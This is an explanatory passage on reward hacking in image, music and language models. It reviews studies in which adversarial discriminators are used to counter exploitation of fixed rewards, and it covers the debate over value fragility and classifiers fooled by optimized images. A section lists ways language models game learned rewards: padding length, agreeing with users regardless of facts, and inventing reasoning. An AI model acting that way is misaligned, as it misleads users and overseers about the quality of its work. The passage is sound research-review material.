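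*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports the same pattern in real image generators. The penalty slowed the growth of the reward, but once runs with and without it reached similar rewards, their pictures showed similar faults. This evidence comes from looking at the pictures, not from counting defects. A real model can also raise its reward in many ways, and a penalty might favour the harmless ones if the original model already used them more often.

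When Liang and colleagues trained only on GenEval, which checks whether the requested objects appear correctly, the model often simplified the background or left it out. Adding HPS as a second reward restored richer scenes and delayed the problem. With enough training, the model could still come to rely on these shortcuts, so they recommend stopping early.

### A discriminator against repetitive chords

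If a fixed reward lets errors accumulate, adding a discriminator that keeps learning might limit them. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade et al., 2025) tested this idea on a program that accompanies a melody with chords. The program must choose each chord before it receives the note the chord will accompany.

The program first learned from existing songs, which gave it varied chords that often failed to fit a live melody. Reinforcement learning then rewarded chords that fitted, as judged by several networks trained to tell true pairs of melody and accompaniment from mismatched ones. The fit improved, but the program began to repeat a few harmonically acceptable chords, and the accompaniment lost much of its variety, as in mode collapse.

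Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that learned to tell the program's chord sequences from those in the songs. It received only the chords, without the melody. The extra reward was

R_adv = −log(1 − D(y))

where D(y) is the estimated probability that the chord sequence y came from a real song. Repeated chords may fit the melody well, but they are easy to tell from real accompaniment. A realistic sequence that ignores the melody, on the other hand, gets a low reward for fit.

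The discriminator could easily have become too strong for the program to learn from. For the first 200 steps, Wu and colleagues updated it once for every five updates of the program. After that, they updated it only when the average of R_adv over the last three steps exceeded 1, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63. Over 1,000 steps, they updated the discriminator only 67 times.

The table shows results on melodies kept out of training. Harmony is the share of time that the melody note belongs to the current chord. Diversity estimates the effective number of different patterns in the accompaniment. ReaLchords is an earlier system trained by reinforcement learning.

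| System | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on songs only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| ReaLchords | 0.484 | 21.0 |
| New system without discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| New system with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Real accompaniment | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator recovered most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony. The gain in diversity was much larger than the variation between three training runs, while the gain in harmony was about as large as that variation. With a different reinforcement learning algorithm, the discriminator raised diversity from 16.9 to 26.6.

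Twelve experienced musicians then played with three of the systems without knowing which was which. They gave the new system the highest average ratings, and it scored significantly higher than ReaLchords on how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt. One musician complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords". The new system had also trained on more songs and with a term that encourages variety, so the discriminator's effect can't be separated out from the ratings. It can be seen by comparing the third and fourth rows of the table, which differ only in the discriminator.

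The discriminator did not prevent every kind of exploitation. The full reward included simple rules against silence, repetition, stopping early and invalid output. When Wu and colleagues removed all the rules, the program produced sequences that did not form valid chords, even with the discriminator still in use. Restoring only the rule against invalid output fixed this. Doubling the discriminator's weight lowered harmony from 0.497 to 0.456, because the program prioritized the discriminator's score over fitting the melody.

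Wu and colleagues also conclude that a penalty for moving away from a reference model was not enough to preserve variety. Their penalty had a weight of only 0.001, so the experiment does not rule out that a stronger one would help.

### Retraining the reward for images

In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) turn the reward model into a discriminator. Their method, Adv-GRPO, starts with the preference predictor PickScore and uses it to train Stable Diffusion 3. The program compares the average score of the generated images with that of a set of reference images. If the generated images score higher, this counts as a sign of reward hacking, and the program retrains part of PickScore to score the references higher and the generated images lower.

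The reference images came from Qwen-Image, another image generator, so "real" in this case means "made by the other model".

| Training of Stable Diffusion 3 | PickScore |
|---|---|
| None | 21.70 |
| Fixed PickScore | 22.82 |
| Fixed PickScore with a penalty for moving away from the original model | 21.84 |
| Adv-GRPO | 22.78 |

The fixed and retrained rewards led to almost the same PickScore, but the pictures differed in quality. Twelve expert evaluators compared images from 100 prompts and favoured Adv-GRPO, which retrains the reward, for image quality 70 per cent of the time. The penalty removed most of the gain in PickScore, and Mao and colleagues report that it also made the pictures look worse.

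Adv-GRPO had an advantage over training with the fixed reward because it also used the reference images. Mao and colleagues therefore also trained Stable Diffusion 3 to imitate the references directly. Evaluators preferred the adversarial method to direct imitation more than 70 per cent of the time for both aesthetics and quality. The adversarial method in that comparison used a reward built on DINOv2 instead of PickScore, so the result does not show how much retraining PickScore contributed.

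Retraining did not remove all of PickScore's errors. The model trained on the retrained PickScore beat the original Stable Diffusion 3 on aesthetics but had somewhat worse image quality. The DINOv2 reward, like Projected GAN, trains only a small head on a frozen encoder. Evaluators rated pictures from the model trained on this reward above the original model's for aesthetics, quality and match to the prompt.

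*AdvDMD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to models that make an image in two or four steps. Its discriminator scores the noisy intermediate images as well as the finished one, so each step has its own reward. The discriminator also keeps training along with the generator. On DPG-Bench, which tests how well pictures follow detailed prompts, a four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained this way scored 84.65. The original model scored 84.55 with 40 steps, and DMD2, an earlier method that also uses a discriminator, scored 82.38 with four.

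Wang and colleagues also trained four-step models on fixed rewards alone. Training on HPS raised the HPS score from 0.282 to 0.324, higher than the original 40-step model's, but other measures of quality fell and the pictures were badly blurred in places. Using fewer steps probably caused some of the blur. Wang and colleagues did not compare their updated discriminator with a frozen copy, so the benchmark results do not show how much the updates helped. AdvFD's comparison of frozen and learning encoders is better evidence on that point.

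In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that a judge and a policy trained together often end up with the same blind spots instead of removing them. The two-feature GAN is a simple example, because updating its discriminator corrected the false preference in *a* but not the blind spot for *b*.

A discriminator also needs examples of good output and rewards resemblance to them. This suited the chord program because its output had drifted away from real music. It would be less suitable for a task whose best answer is unlike any of the examples.

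### Discriminators and language models

The survey lists several ways language models exploit learned rewards. They may write at unnecessary length, agree with the user regardless of the facts, or invent reasoning to support an answer. A discriminator trained on good human answers could in principle penalize unnecessary length, since length is easy to detect. It would have more trouble penalizing invented reasoning that resembles genuine reasoning.

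A language model produces text in discrete units called tokens, so the discriminator's slope cannot pass back through the choice of each token the way it can through pixels. SeqGAN worked around this in 2017 by using the discriminator's score as a reward. Wu and colleagues observe that such methods have since largely fallen out of favour, and that recent work with language models applies them to particular tasks, such as detecting fake news. Other researchers have kept the usual reward model and made it harder to exploit by training it on adversarial examples. The chord program is a transformer that produces tokens one by one, as language models do, but it has only eight layers, so its results are weak evidence about large language models.

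### Typical faces and the "faciest possible" face

Generated faces have also served as evidence in a debate about whether AI systems can learn human values. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that value is fragile because leaving out a single component, such as our dislike of boredom, could make an otherwise ideal future worthless. Katja Grace replied in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that one could equally call human faces fragile, since a face without a nose looks wrong. Yet generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. Grace argued that systems trained on a lot of data tend to make small errors rather than drop whole components, and that the case for fragility has little bearing on small errors.

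The evidence from GANs supports this for features that nearly every example shares, such as the nose in pictures of faces. But generators left out less common things, such as the people in ProGAN's pictures of churches. A component of human values that appears in only some of the examples might be left out in the same way.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that the "faciest possible" image would not look like a face. The concern is that a system searching for whatever scores highest on its learned idea of a good outcome can find the places where that idea is wrong. Others answered that face generators produce typical faces and do not maximize a score.

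That answer needs a qualification for GANs, because the generator does train to raise a score. But the discriminator's scoring changes throughout training, and an ideal discriminator paired with a perfect generator gives every face a score of 0.5, so no face scores higher than another.

Typical and highest-scoring outputs can differ even when the score has no errors. Suppose an "image" consists of 12,288 numbers, each drawn independently from a standard bell curve, and the score is the probability density. The highest-scoring image is all zeros, but a random draw almost always lies about 111 units away from it, since the typical distance is the square root of 12,288. A program that maximized this score would produce an image unlike any of its examples.

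### Images optimized for a classifier

Experiments with image classifiers test Soares's claim more directly. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) repeatedly altered images and kept the versions that a classifier assigned to some class with higher confidence. Many of the resulting images looked like static or abstract patterns, but the classifier often labelled them as a particular object or animal with more than 99 per cent confidence. Barratt and Sharma's optimized images, which got a far higher Inception Score than real photographs, are a later example of the same effect.

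Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the classifier with the fooling images as an additional class and searched again. Retraining made the ImageNet classifier harder to exploit, and its median confidence in the new images fell from 88 to 12 per cent. Retraining did not have this effect for handwritten digits, where the search kept finding new fooling images that the classifier labelled with very high confidence, even after many rounds.

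The way the classifier trains matters too. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used a classifier trained to withstand small changes to its input:

min_θ E[max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(x + δ, y)]

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, L is its loss on an image x with the correct label y, and δ is the change of size ε or less that raises the loss on that image the most. This training discourages the classifier from relying on faint patterns that a small change could erase.

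They started from a blurry random image and changed its pixels to raise the score for a chosen class. This produced recognisable animals and objects without a generator or discriminator. Raising a score can produce sensible images, then, if the scoring model responds to the features that people use. But the search stayed within a fixed distance of the starting image, so it did not look for the highest-scoring image overall. Soares's claim about that image could still be true of a robust classifier.

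Generators trained on a reward model fall between these cases. They start by producing typical images and move towards higher-scoring ones, so the outcome depends on both the reward model and how far training goes. When Janus-Pro was trained on HPS, its pictures first became more attractive, then oversaturated, and its scores began to collapse less than halfway through the run.
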